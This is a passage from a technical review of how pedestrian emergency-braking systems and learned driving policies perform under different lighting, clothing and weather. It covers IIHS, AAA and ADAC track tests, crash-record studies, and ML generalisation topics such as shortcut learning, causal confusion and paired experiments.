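IIHS's earlier night-time ratings partly predicted these results. The Forester had earned the top rating, "superior", and the CR-V the next one down, "advanced". IIHS had not rated the CX-5. The Forester's rating matched its performance well under new lighting and clothing, but the CR-V's did not. Without street lighting and on low beams, the CR-V failed to slow for a mannequin dressed in black, although this clothing was similar to the black shirt and blue trousers in IIHS's standard test.

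### Reflective clothing

Retroreflective strips shine brightly in a car's headlights because they send light back towards its source. On the joints and limbs, they also help drivers recognise the movement of a walking person from a distance. In Kidd and Spivey's trial, however, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any run with the strips, although both had slowed for the same mannequin in plain black when there was enough light. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the bright strips on black clothing as separate pieces rather than as a whole person.

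Real work clothes have strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which might keep the outline of the body visible. AAA's trial used such clothing. At night it made no difference to the Camry, while the Malibu and the Tesla avoided more collisions than before. The Accord no longer responded and hit the mannequin at full speed in all five runs. Across the four cars, the number of collisions avoided rose from 12 to 13, so the average alone would have hidden the most serious failure in the trial.

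The Accord's AEB triggered in three of the ten night runs, all of them among the five with ordinary clothing. That might be chance, since three triggers would all fall in those five runs about one time in twelve even if clothing made no difference. But Kidd and Spivey had already found that another recent Honda never slowed for a reflective jacket, at any light level. Taken together, the two trials suggest that Honda's systems of that period probably had a weakness with reflective clothing.

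ADAC tested six more cars in October 2026: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. At night, the testers first found the highest speed at which each car still avoided an adult and a child mannequin without reflective clothing. They used that speed as the baseline when they repeated the scenario with different clothing. All six cars avoided the adult mannequin in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When it wore the standard work clothes of builders, police and rescue crews, almost all the cars detected it too late or not at all. Almost all also failed when the child mannequin wore reflective clothing and a school bag.

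A car tested at the highest speed at which it can still avoid the mannequin has no margin, so even a slight delay in detection will cause a collision. ADAC's method may therefore exaggerate small effects, and some cars might have hit the mannequin on a second attempt even without a change of clothes. The vest test largely removes this concern for the adult mannequin, because all six cars passed it with no extra margin. There was no such test for the child mannequin. ADAC warns against comparing the cars with each other, since each was tested at its own speed.

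Accounts of the Mercedes CLA differ because it did well in one scenario and badly in another. It was the only car to detect the child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that, with the adult in work clothes, the CLA warned too late or braked only partly, and did not always prevent the collision.

ADAC suspects that the software misclassifies what the sensors detect. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* notes that the six cars included some with only cameras and some with cameras and radar. No single type of sensor therefore explains the failures. According to dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, ADAC's spokesman said that reflective strips close to the ground may confuse the systems. This would explain why work trousers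 caused trouble and a vest did not. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Honda in Kidd and Spivey's trial also failed with a reflective jacket and plain black trousers.

One obvious possible cause is that the training data included too few people in reflective clothing. But the strips could also overexpose the camera image and hide the body's outline, or a hand-written filter that discards bright objects such as road signs to prevent false alarms could discard the pedestrian too. All three faults would look the same in a track test. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to examine the detector's output, or retrain the detector on suitable images and repeat the trial, and only the maker can do that for production cars. PA Media's *Car safety tech has ‘blind spot’ for high-vis jackets, study suggests* quotes a statement from Mazda that its engineers are using the IIHS results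 to improve its systems.

Kidd and Spivey note that testing organisations around the world use mannequins built to common specifications, which may encourage carmakers to design systems too narrowly around them. They recommend varying the clothing in tests. ADAC still advises pedestrians to wear reflective clothing because it judges that the benefit of being visible to drivers outweighs the risk of an AEB failure.

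### Rain and fog

In spring 2026 ADAC tested AEB in bad weather, using a hall that can reproduce the same rain or fog for every car. Six cars drove at 30 km/h towards either a mannequin crossing at 5 km/h or a stationary car with its rear lights on, according to Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo?*. ADAC ran each scenario three times, or twice if the first two results agreed. One set-up used a spotlight to imitate a low sun shining through fog, according to Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes*.

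The Mercedes CLA scored highest, at 92%, followed by the Nio EL6 (88%), Tesla Model Y (78%), Subaru Impreza (77%), Volkswagen T-Roc (65%) and BYD Seal (38%). No car handled every scenario. The cars did worst in dense fog, where most failed to respond to the pedestrian or the stationary car.

Cars with more types of sensors did not always perform better. The Nio had cameras, radar and, unlike the other cars, lidar, but it responded poorly or not at all when visibility fell below 20 m. Fog droplets scatter lidar's laser light much as they scatter headlights. The Tesla and the Subaru, which had only cameras, did better than the Volkswagen, which also had radar.

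At 30 km/h a car needs about 7 m to stop on a wet road, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s². A system that detected the obstacle at 15 m would still have had about a second before it had to brake, so stopping distance alone doesn't explain these failures. At 60 km/h it could, because the car then needs more than 20 m to stop and a camera can't see that far in dense fog. ADAC's scores therefore apply to fairly slow driving and don't measure how the cars perform in fog on a country road.

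The CLA stopped for obstacles in dense fog, but in light fog with rain it once began to brake for the crossing pedestrian and then released the brakes for no apparent reason. On a real road it would have hit the person. Tests in only clear air and dense fog would not have revealed this failure.

The cars also differed in the warnings they gave the driver, which matter because a driver who knows that AEB is off can at least slow down. The Subaru displayed a message that visibility was limited and switched its system off, which ADAC considered exemplary. The Tesla sometimes failed to brake but warned of the obstacle in every scenario. The BYD barely reacted in heavy rain or dense fog and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

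Euro NCAP announced that its ratings would account for bad weather from 2026, using data from carmakers instead of its own tests. According to Interia, ADAC ran its trials partly to see whether such data can be trusted. That concern is reasonable, because one current car scored 38% without warning its driver.

### Crash records

To find out how many people AEB saves, researchers compare the crash records of cars with and without it. Track trials can't show this, because real pedestrians don't cross at a planned moment in front of a car moving at a steady speed. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS studied nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving vehicles from model years 2017 to 2020. IIHS reports that vehicles with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it, and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. Cicchino adjusted for drivers' age and gender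 and for headlight quality, but buyers who choose the system may also drive more carefully in ways that these adjustments miss.

For about 650 of these crashes, Cicchino had details of the light, the speed limit and the car's movements. AEB reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial lighting at dawn, dusk or night. It made no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with a limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning.

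The result for lit roads is reassuring about the gap in FMVSS 127. Makers developed these cars when IIHS was rating pedestrian AEB only in daylight, yet in the crash records the systems worked about as well under street lighting as they did by day. They seem to have had no effect when the cars were turning, which both the IIHS ratings and the FMVSS 127 tests leave out.

AEB can fail in most emergencies and still prevent a third of crashes, because drivers also brake and even a small reduction in speed can give a pedestrian time to get clear. The 33% reduction is therefore compatible with Kidd and Spivey's trial, in which two of three cars usually hit the mannequin at 10 and 20 lux. It means that AEB helps about as much under street lamps as it does by day, but not that it is reliable there.

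Crash records alone can't show that darkness caused AEB to fail on unlit roads. Many of those roads are also fast roads, where AEB had no effect either, so high speed alone could explain the result. The track trials hold speed constant. In them, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues found that the highest speed at which cars avoided a crash fell from 67 to 49 km/h with low beams alone, so darkness matters by itself. Both figures are below 80 km/h, which fits the lack of benefit on fast roads.

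The finding of no difference on unlit roads is also uncertain, because with about 650 crashes divided among three kinds of lighting, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The cars studied are now old, too. IIHS noted in 2022 that the best night-time systems were too new to appear in the study, and AAA's later results suggest that the effect on dark roads may have improved since. A 2026 car may therefore give some protection there.

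A larger 2025 study came from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share vehicle data with NHTSA, and covered model years 2015 to 2023. Overall, pedestrian AEB was associated with 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, compared with the 27% reduction in Cicchino's study. Part of the difference may be that the 9% figure includes crashes with cyclists, whom many of these systems could not detect. The reduction in crashes into the back of another vehicle was much larger, rising from 46% for the oldest models to 52% for the newest.

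### Needless braking

A system that brakes for a shadow has also failed to generalise, and it may cause a rear-end collision. The track trials described above measured only braking for real targets, not how often the same cars brake when nothing is there.

Most public evidence on false alarms comes from complaints. Besides the truck drivers' reports of braking at overpass shadows and guardrails, NHTSA has received many complaints about cars. In February 2022 it opened two investigations into unexpected braking, one covering recent Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints and the other covering Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278. Many of the Tesla drivers were using adaptive cruise control at the time, so AEB may not have caused the braking.

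The Honda complaints concerned earlier versions of the two models that later missed mannequins in the AAA and IIHS trials. Despite the usual trade-off between false alarms and missed pedestrians, a detector that separates pedestrians poorly from their surroundings can make both errors often, and adjusting its sensitivity will not fix the poor separation.

Complaints can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Many owners never report false alarms, and some report braking that was justified by something they had not seen. Drivers also rarely know the light level or what the camera detected. News coverage can prompt many complaints about one brand, so the totals for Tesla and Honda are a poor guide to which cars brake needlessly more often.

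Measuring the rate of needless braking properly takes a lot of driving. Suppose a maker wants to show that its cars brake needlessly less than once in 40,000 km, or about once every two or three years for a typical driver. If these events happen independently and at a constant rate $r$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $L$ kilometres is $e^{-rL}$. At a rate of one in 40,000 km, this chance falls below 5% after about 120,000 km, so the cars must cover that distance without braking needlessly. No test track could reasonably supply this distance with realistic scenery. Three thousand customers' cars can cover it in a day at 40 km each, but usually only the maker can read their logs.

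## Why passing at two conditions need not mean passing between them

Several companies asked NHTSA to run the night tests in FMVSS 127 under city street lighting. Hyundai's American technical centre pointed out that 82% of pedestrian deaths happen in urban areas, which are rarely as dark as 0.2 lux. NHTSA refused when it issued the standard in May 2024. It called 0.2 lux or less the "worst lighting case" and reasoned that a system that could handle it would also perform well with more light, such as under street lamps.

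### The case for testing only the extremes

NHTSA's reasoning assumes that performance is worst at the extremes. Let $p(x)$ be how well a policy performs in condition $x$, and let $a$ and $b$ be two tested conditions. The assumption is that for every $x$ between them,

$$p(x) \ge \min\big(p(a),\, p(b)\big)$$

A policy that passes at two conditions also passes between them if its performance only worsens as the condition gets harsher, because passing the harshest test then covers everything milder. The same is true if performance has a single peak in the middle. The inference fails if performance dips below both tested values anywhere in between.

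For light, the assumption has a physical basis. A camera that collects less light produces a noisier image, in which a pedestrian is harder to distinguish from the road. Much of the evidence from production cars fits this, such as the Mazda that mostly slowed more as the street lighting increased. The assumption also saves a lot of testing, because one hard test replaces many easier ones.

Assuming that safety changes in only one direction as a condition changes can be useful even if the assumption is only mostly true. In *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) computed the chance that a simulated car with a learned obstacle detector would brake in time. Their software had to follow every way the car's distance and speed might develop. They assumed that being further from the obstacle is always at least as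 safe, which let them ignore the branches that led to safer states and made the analysis about ten times faster. The assumption failed in some states, because a car slightly closer to an obstacle can sometimes detect it better, but the results still did not overstate the car's safety. However, physics supports the assumption much more strongly for distance and speed than for light.

NHTSA rejected this assumption for speed when Honda proposed testing only the worst-case combinations of speed, gap and braking by the car ahead. It replied that in its past tests, cars had sometimes avoided the target at a higher speed and hit it at a lower one. The standard therefore covers a range of speeds, although it covers only the two extremes of lighting.

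### Why the middle can be harder

A lux reading measures how much light falls on the road, but an image also depends on where the light comes from. Suppose a car's headlamps make a pedestrian on an unlit road five times as bright as the road behind. A street lamp beyond the pedestrian brightens that stretch of road but adds little light to the side of the pedestrian facing the car. If the lamp makes the road five times brighter, the pedestrian and the road match in brightness and the pedestrian's outline nearly disappears, leaving only colour and shadow as cues. A stronger lamp makes the pedestrian a dark silhouette that is easy to detect again. Detection could therefore be good in darkness, poor under a moderate lamp and good under a strong one.

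A low sun can provide thousands of lux, but its glare can still wash out part of a camera image. NHTSA excluded low sun from the tests because it can cause "sensor anomalies" that make results hard to repeat. The agency agreed that driving in direct sunlight is a real safety issue but had too little data to write a test for it. Partial shadow mixes bright and dark areas in a way that uniform daylight and uniform darkness do not, so a camera that sets its exposure for a sunlit street may record a pedestrian's shaded legs as almost black.

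Dusk is not simply a halfway point between day and night, partly because headlamps switch on suddenly. The light fades until they do, so the road just ahead of the car may be darkest in the last minutes before they come on. Something similar happened in the simulator that Ghalan and colleagues used. Low sun left their whole arterial road in shadow with no artificial light, which changed the camera image more than night did. At night, the headlamps brightened about a quarter of the pixels, while the rest became even darker. A larger change in the image doesn't always cause a larger steering error.

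### A bound from smoothness

A weaker premise is that a policy's error changes gradually as conditions change. Let $E(x)$ be the difference between the policy's braking command and the correct one in condition $x$, on a scale from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking). Suppose that the error is at most $e$ at every tested condition, that neighbouring tests are $h$ apart, and that the error changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between conditions. Any condition between two tests is at most $h/2$ from the nearer one, so

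$$E(x) \le e + \frac{Lh}{2}$$

It makes sense to measure the distance between light levels in factors of ten, because eyes and cameras deal with ratios of brightness. The range from 0.2 to 2,000 lux spans four factors of ten, so testing only at the ends gives $h = 4$. The table shows the bound when $e = 0.05$.

| Fastest change in error per factor of ten ($L$) | Light levels tested | $h$ | Largest possible error in between |
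|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 2,000 lux | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 and 2,000 lux | 4 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2, 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 lux | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 21 evenly spaced levels | 0.2 | 0.10 |

A bound of 1.05 is useless, since no error on this scale can exceed 1. Three extra tests reduce it to 0.30, which is informative but not reassuring. An error of 0.30 could mean braking at only 70% of full force, and a car at 60 km/h that brakes this way from the last safe moment hits the target at about 33 km/h. Reducing the bound to 0.10 requires testing at 21 light levels, and the number of tests multiplies when speed, weather and clothing also vary.

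This bound can't be improved without knowing more about the policy, because an error that grows at the rate $L$ from both tests reaches the bound halfway between them. Calculating the bound also requires a measured error at each test, which a pass or fail result doesn't provide.

For emergency braking, the assumption of a finite $L$ is doubtful. A system that triggers at a threshold jumps from no braking to full braking, so a tiny change in conditions can change the error from 0 to 1, and no finite $L$ exists. AAA's Honda Accord behaved much like this, sometimes stopping cleanly and sometimes hitting at full speed in the same night test. The bound is better suited to outputs that vary continuously, such as a steering angle or a detector's confidence. Even for those, an engineer would need to test separately above and below the light level at which the headlamps switch on.

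### Why the rate of change is hard to know

An engineer with access to a network's weights can calculate an upper limit on $L$ by multiplying together the most that each layer can amplify a change in its input. This limit is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the product is about a million, although real images may never come close to doubling the change in every layer at once. The steepest change measured between sampled conditions in test runs gives only a lower limit on $L$, because a steeper change may lie between two samples.

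Tighter calculations exist, but they take a lot of computation as networks grow. Ghalan and colleagues trained small networks specifically to make useful limits on the steering possible to compute. Among networks with the same number of neurons, deeper ones gave limits 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as shallower ones. To find $L$, the engineer needs to know not only how the steering responds to pixels but also how the pixels change with the light, which depends on the scene, the headlamps and the camera's automatic exposure.

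### Policies that agree on every test

Without a known limit on $L$, test results fit many different policies. Let $t$ be the number of factors of ten above 0.2 lux, so that the dark test is at $t = 0$ and the daylight test at $t = 4$. A pedestrian is ahead and the correct command is full braking. Policy A always brakes fully. Policy B outputs

$$b(t) = 1 - \frac{t(4-t)}{4}$$

Both policies brake fully at 0.2 and 2,000 lux, so if training and testing use only those two levels, the policies get identical results in both. At 20 lux, the recommended level for pedestrian crossings, policy B doesn't brake at all. A test at 20 lux would reveal that failure, but it wouldn't reveal the failures of another policy that brakes properly at 20 lux but not at 2 or 200. For any finite list of tested conditions, some function is correct at all of them and wrong in between.

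Training tends to produce simple functions, so a policy as odd as policy B may be unlikely, but training doesn't reliably produce the same function each time. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained versions of the same model that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The versions performed equally well on examples kept back from training, but differently on stress tests with altered data. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical scans, language and health records. They didn't test driving, but the result suggests that track tests of one version of a car's software are weak evidence about a retrained version.

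Some failures don't depend on the seed. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen versions of their arterial policy, using eight seeds and two network sizes, and none passed a strict driving test. Every version that reached the fog laps failed in the fog. A failure shared by every version suggests a problem with the road, the training data or the method rather than an unlucky choice of starting weights.

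### Shortcuts

The simplest rule that fits the data may be the wrong one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails in more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network performed well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

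At least three rules could sort the original pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels. Testing on held-out pictures from the same source can't show which rule the network learned, however many pictures are used. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that larger datasets don't remove the problem by themselves, because they usually contain systematic patterns too. The network's design can help, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used position in this way.

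For instance, a pedestrian detector could learn to use the shadow at a person's feet by day and legs lit by headlamps at night. It would pass tests in both conditions but could miss people on an evenly lit street at dusk, where neither cue is present.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides direct evidence of shortcuts in driving policies. It tested seven recent driving models in simulation. One of them, PlanT 2.0, receives the true positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, so poor perception can't explain its mistakes. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, a situation rarely included in standard training data, its score fell by almost 70% compared with familiar versions of the same routes. The paper concludes that PlanT 2.0 had learned the exact sizes and positions of familiar obstacles too closely.

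### Causal confusion

A policy trained by behaviour cloning can learn a shortcut, relying on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot can infer the cup's position from the bowl's and succeed in every demonstration, but it will reach for the wrong place once someone moves the bowl.

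de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a driving policy whose camera image includes the dashboard. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes. The policy can copy the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the indicator is on, so it scores well on recorded data. On the road, the indicator comes on only after the policy has braked, so the policy has no reason to start. With the dashboard hidden, the same network would have to learn from the pedestrian instead. More information can therefore make a cloned policy worse.

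Information about the past can have the same effect. A driver's action is usually the same as it was a moment earlier, so a policy can score well by repeating the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and records five images a second. The right action is to stay still in 149 of the 150 images, so a policy that always copies the previous action is correct 99.3% of the time but never moves off.

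de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving game in which a policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. When the two policies drove, the one with the extra information averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, and people had to intervene 2.9 times against 1.3. The collision figures varied widely between runs, but all the driving measures favoured the policy that had done worse on recorded data. An open-loop test would have picked the wrong policy.

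As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training a policy that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the policy drive or by consulting the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look to steer training towards the parts of the image that matter.

### How small errors grow

A cloned policy faces another problem even in the conditions it trained on. Its own mistakes can take it to places the expert never visited. Suppose a policy makes a wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in situations familiar from the expert's driving, and that each wrong decision costs 1. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong too. If that mistake happens at step $t$ of a drive lasting $T$ steps, it costs $T - t + 1$. Adding up the possibilities gives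 an expected cost of at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The worst-case number of wrong decisions grows with the square of the length of the drive. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the limit as $T^2\varepsilon$ for $T$ steps and a mistake rate of $\varepsilon$ on familiar steps. This limit also covers policies whose mistakes cluster near the start. At five decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 300 steps. With one mistake per thousand familiar steps, a policy that always recovered at once would make 0.3 wrong decisions on average, but the worst case is about 45. For a two-minute drive, the worst case rises to about 180.

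DAgger reduces this growth because each round of training adds the situations that the policy itself got into, along with the expert's corrections. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is now measured on the policy's own driving, so it includes errors made in the situations that follow a mistake.

To see why the cost becomes linear in $T$, suppose the policy drives for the first few steps and the expert then takes over. Giving the policy one more step adds cost only if it makes a mistake there, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$. If one mistake adds at most $u$ when the expert drives from then on, handing over all $T$ steps one at a time adds at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the expert can always undo a mistake at a cost of no more than ten steps, the limit for the one-minute drive falls from about 45 to 3.

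Ross and colleagues tried both methods in a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were too alike for the policy to learn how to recover. The DAgger policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. The theory guarantees success only after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length of the drive, but DAgger needed far fewer here.

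The linear limit has demanding assumptions. An expert must be available to label every situation, including dangerous ones, and training must find a policy with a low error rate across all of them. The proof also assumes that the training loss has a mathematically convenient form, which it generally lacks for deep networks. Most importantly, mistakes must be recoverable. A steering policy that drifts 20 cm can return to the middle of the lane, but once a car is too close to stop, even a perfect driver can't avoid the crash by braking. DAgger's advantage is therefore much smaller for emergency braking. DAgger also doesn't cover new light or weather conditions unless the policy drives in them during training, so a policy that has learned to recover from drifting at noon may not recover at dusk.

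### Worst cases and real policies

Later findings differ on how serious compounding is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning without DAgger can limit the performance gap between the policy and the expert to linear growth with task length. Their proof requires a particular training loss, an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a network that can represent the expert exactly and uses the same weights at every step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not grow with task length.

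Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a more pessimistic result for actions such as steering, which can take any value in a range. They constructed systems in which a smooth cloned policy's error grows exponentially with time, even though disturbances die out if nobody acts. The recordings fit two possible systems equally well, and whatever the policy learns, it destabilises one of them. They argue that Foster's kind of guarantee requires matching the expert more closely than is possible with continuous actions. They also found ways to avoid the problem in their examples, including using recordings that cover a wider range of situations and having the policy commit to several actions at a time.

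The two results are compatible because a worst-case proof needs only one system in which cloning fails, while the walking robot result comes from a single ordinary task. Likewise, policy B and the smoothness bound prove that a policy can pass at 0.2 and 2,000 lux and fail at 20 lux, but we can't use them to estimate how many trained policies do. That number depends on the training data, the network and the road, and only experiments can measure it.

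## Experiments that change one condition at a time

A policy may score lower on night drives than on day drives because of the dark, or because the night drives happened to include more pedestrians or sharper bends. A paired experiment rules out the second explanation by running the policy twice in the same scene, with one thing changed between the runs, and comparing the results. Kidd and Spivey's clothing trial came close to this design on a track. A simulator or an image editor can match the two versions of a scene more exactly.

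### What a paired difference measures

Running each scene under both conditions can give firmer evidence than running different scenes under each, with the same number of runs. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 runs by day and 70 of 100 by night. If the 200 runs used unrelated scenes, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time. Now suppose the policy drove the same 100 scenes by day and by night, and that 15 scenes failed only at night, 5 failed only by day, and the other 80 had the same result both times. If darkness made no difference, the 20 scenes that changed would tend to split evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

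Even when only one condition changes, results still vary by chance because simulated traffic differs between runs. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs of SimLingo, a driving model built on a language model, on a standard set of 220 simulated routes. Its success rate averaged 67.3%, with a spread of about 2 points between repeats. A 2-point drop between two conditions would therefore be weak evidence that the change affected such a model.

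A paired difference measures how sensitive a policy is to a change, not how safe it is, because the difference is zero both for a policy that crashes in every scene and for one that never crashes.

### Unfamiliar obstacles in simulation

*Fail2Drive*, the simulated test in which PlanT 2.0 failed at blocked roads, consists of 100 matched pairs of routes in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Gerstenecker and colleagues kept the place and the traffic the same within each pair. One route contains a standard CARLA situation or no special event, and the other adds one of 17 new kinds of scenario. The routes are short, averaging 219 m, so the cause of a failure is usually clear. The generalisation gap is the fall in performance from familiar conditions to matched unfamiliar ones.

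The table shows the share of routes that each model completed successfully, averaged over three runs. The last row is a planner made of hand-written rules.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
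| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

On unfamiliar routes, the seven learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. Orion's fell the least, but it still completed fewer of these routes than four of the other models.

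For emergency braking, the results by type of scenario matter more than the average. Gerstenecker and colleagues reported these results for the four strongest models, using a score that combines success with penalties for driving errors. The score fell by only 7% when the car had to slow or stop for something that merely looked unusual, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. Even some of that fall overstates the danger, because SimLingo's stop-sign offences rose from 6% to 33% of runs when the signs were partly covered, but it still stopped, though too far from the line.

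The score fell by 34% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle. Some models had learned shortcuts for this task. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at steering around roadworks, but 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was removed.

The largest fall, 54%, came in situations that called for behaviour rare in the training data. In one, a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo hit them in 87% of runs, and its language output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. FMVSS 127 includes a similar test, but with one adult instead of a group.

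In another test, a wall blocked the road, and the car had to stop and wait a minute until the simulator removed the wall. In four out of five runs, the wall carried a full-size photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. The photograph can't fully explain the drop. SimLingo sometimes planned a path along the road in the photograph and even identified a car in it, but the models also scored 0 on the runs with a plain brick wall. PlanT 2.0 doesn't use camera images at all, and TransFuser++ crashed even though a photograph doesn't change what its lidar measures.

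In the pairs that tested the wall, the blocked roads and the walking pedestrians, the familiar route was an ordinary drive with no obstacle, so the fall in score reflects both unfamiliarity and a harder task. Replacing a pedestrian with a deer comes much closer to changing only familiarity, and the models did far better in that comparison.

### The rule-based planner

The rule-based planner PDMLite-F2D lost only 1.8% of its success rate, which shows that the new scenarios are solvable. It reads the true state of the simulated world, so it never has to recognise a pedestrian in an image. Gerstenecker and colleagues also extended it specifically to handle these scenarios, whereas the rules of *Fail2Drive* forbid training learned models on them. Because of these advantages, its smaller loss does not show that written rules generalise 13 times better than learned policies.

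PlanT 2.0 doesn't have to recognise objects either, yet it lost 31.8%. That leaves two explanations. Written rules may cope better with new situations, or PDMLite-F2D may have done well because its developers knew the test situations in advance. Running the original planner, without the extensions, on the same routes would help distinguish between them.

### Darkness and storms in simulation

None of the 17 scenario classes in *Fail2Drive* changes the light or the weather. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied both in *WZPlanner*, replaying 76 simulated roadworks layouts on a clear day, at foggy dusk and on a stormy night. They scored each drive from 0 to 100. Their own camera-based model averaged 66.3 by day, 63.8 at dusk and 58.4 at night. SimLingo's average hardly changed, at 60.6, 60.6 and 60.3.

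SimLingo's average score stayed level, but its scores on different layouts moved in opposite directions. On the 16 layouts in one simulated town, its score rose from 54.4 on the clear day to 74.7 on the stormy night, so its score on the other 60 layouts must have fallen from about 62 to 56. With so few layouts, some of this may be chance. Sahu and colleagues found that their best model's 5-point lead over SimLingo on the same routes was not statistically significant.

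The three settings also changed light and weather together, so the scores can't show which one mattered. The scores also reveal little about learned braking in Sahu and colleagues' own model, because a hand-written rule controlled its speed using a separate lidar.

Standard benchmarks are no substitute for experiments that change one condition at a time. Bench2Drive, the set of 220 routes on which Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo, has 53 routes that start at night and only 8 that start at dawn or dusk, according to counts in *TrajWAM* (2026). All 8 dawn and dusk routes and 44 of the night routes have bad weather, compared with fewer than half of the day routes, so comparing day with night also means comparing better weather with worse. With only 8 routes at dawn and dusk, a single failure changes the success rate for those conditions by 12.5 percentage points.

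### Editing real images

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, applied the paired design to photographs. They took real camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two altered copies of each, one with the pedestrian erased and the background filled in, and one darkened. Six released driving policies then planned a path for the next 2.5 seconds from each version. To check the edits, the researchers ran a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in every original, in 8.5% of the erased versions and in 89.9% of the darkened ones.

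Their lighting ratio compares how far the two edits move the plan. Let $X^O_t$ be the planned position at time $t$ for the original image, $X^R_t$ the position with the pedestrian removed and $X^N_t$ the position with the image darkened. Then

$$\text{lighting ratio} = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert X^O_t - X^R_t \rVert}{\text{mean of } \lVert X^O_t - X^N_t \rVert}$$

where each mean covers the whole 2.5 seconds and all the frames. For example, if removing the pedestrian moves the plan by 0.2 m on average and darkening moves it by 0.8 m, the ratio is 0.25. Darkening then has four times the effect of the pedestrian.

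All six policies had ratios below 0.5. The table also shows how darkening changed the planned speed and the clearance from the pedestrian. The last column shows how often the plan hit the pedestrian when Yang and colleagues set the car's speed to 8 m/s (29 km/h), first with the pedestrian in the image and then with the pedestrian erased.

| Policy | Lighting ratio | Planned speed in the dark | Clearance in the dark | Collisions, pedestrian shown / erased |
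|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | +37% | −0.37 m | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.23 | +12% | −0.24 m | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 | −8% | +0.15 m | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | +16% | −0.47 m | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | −0.3% | No real change | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.25 | −2% | +0.03 m | 11.2% / 11.2% |

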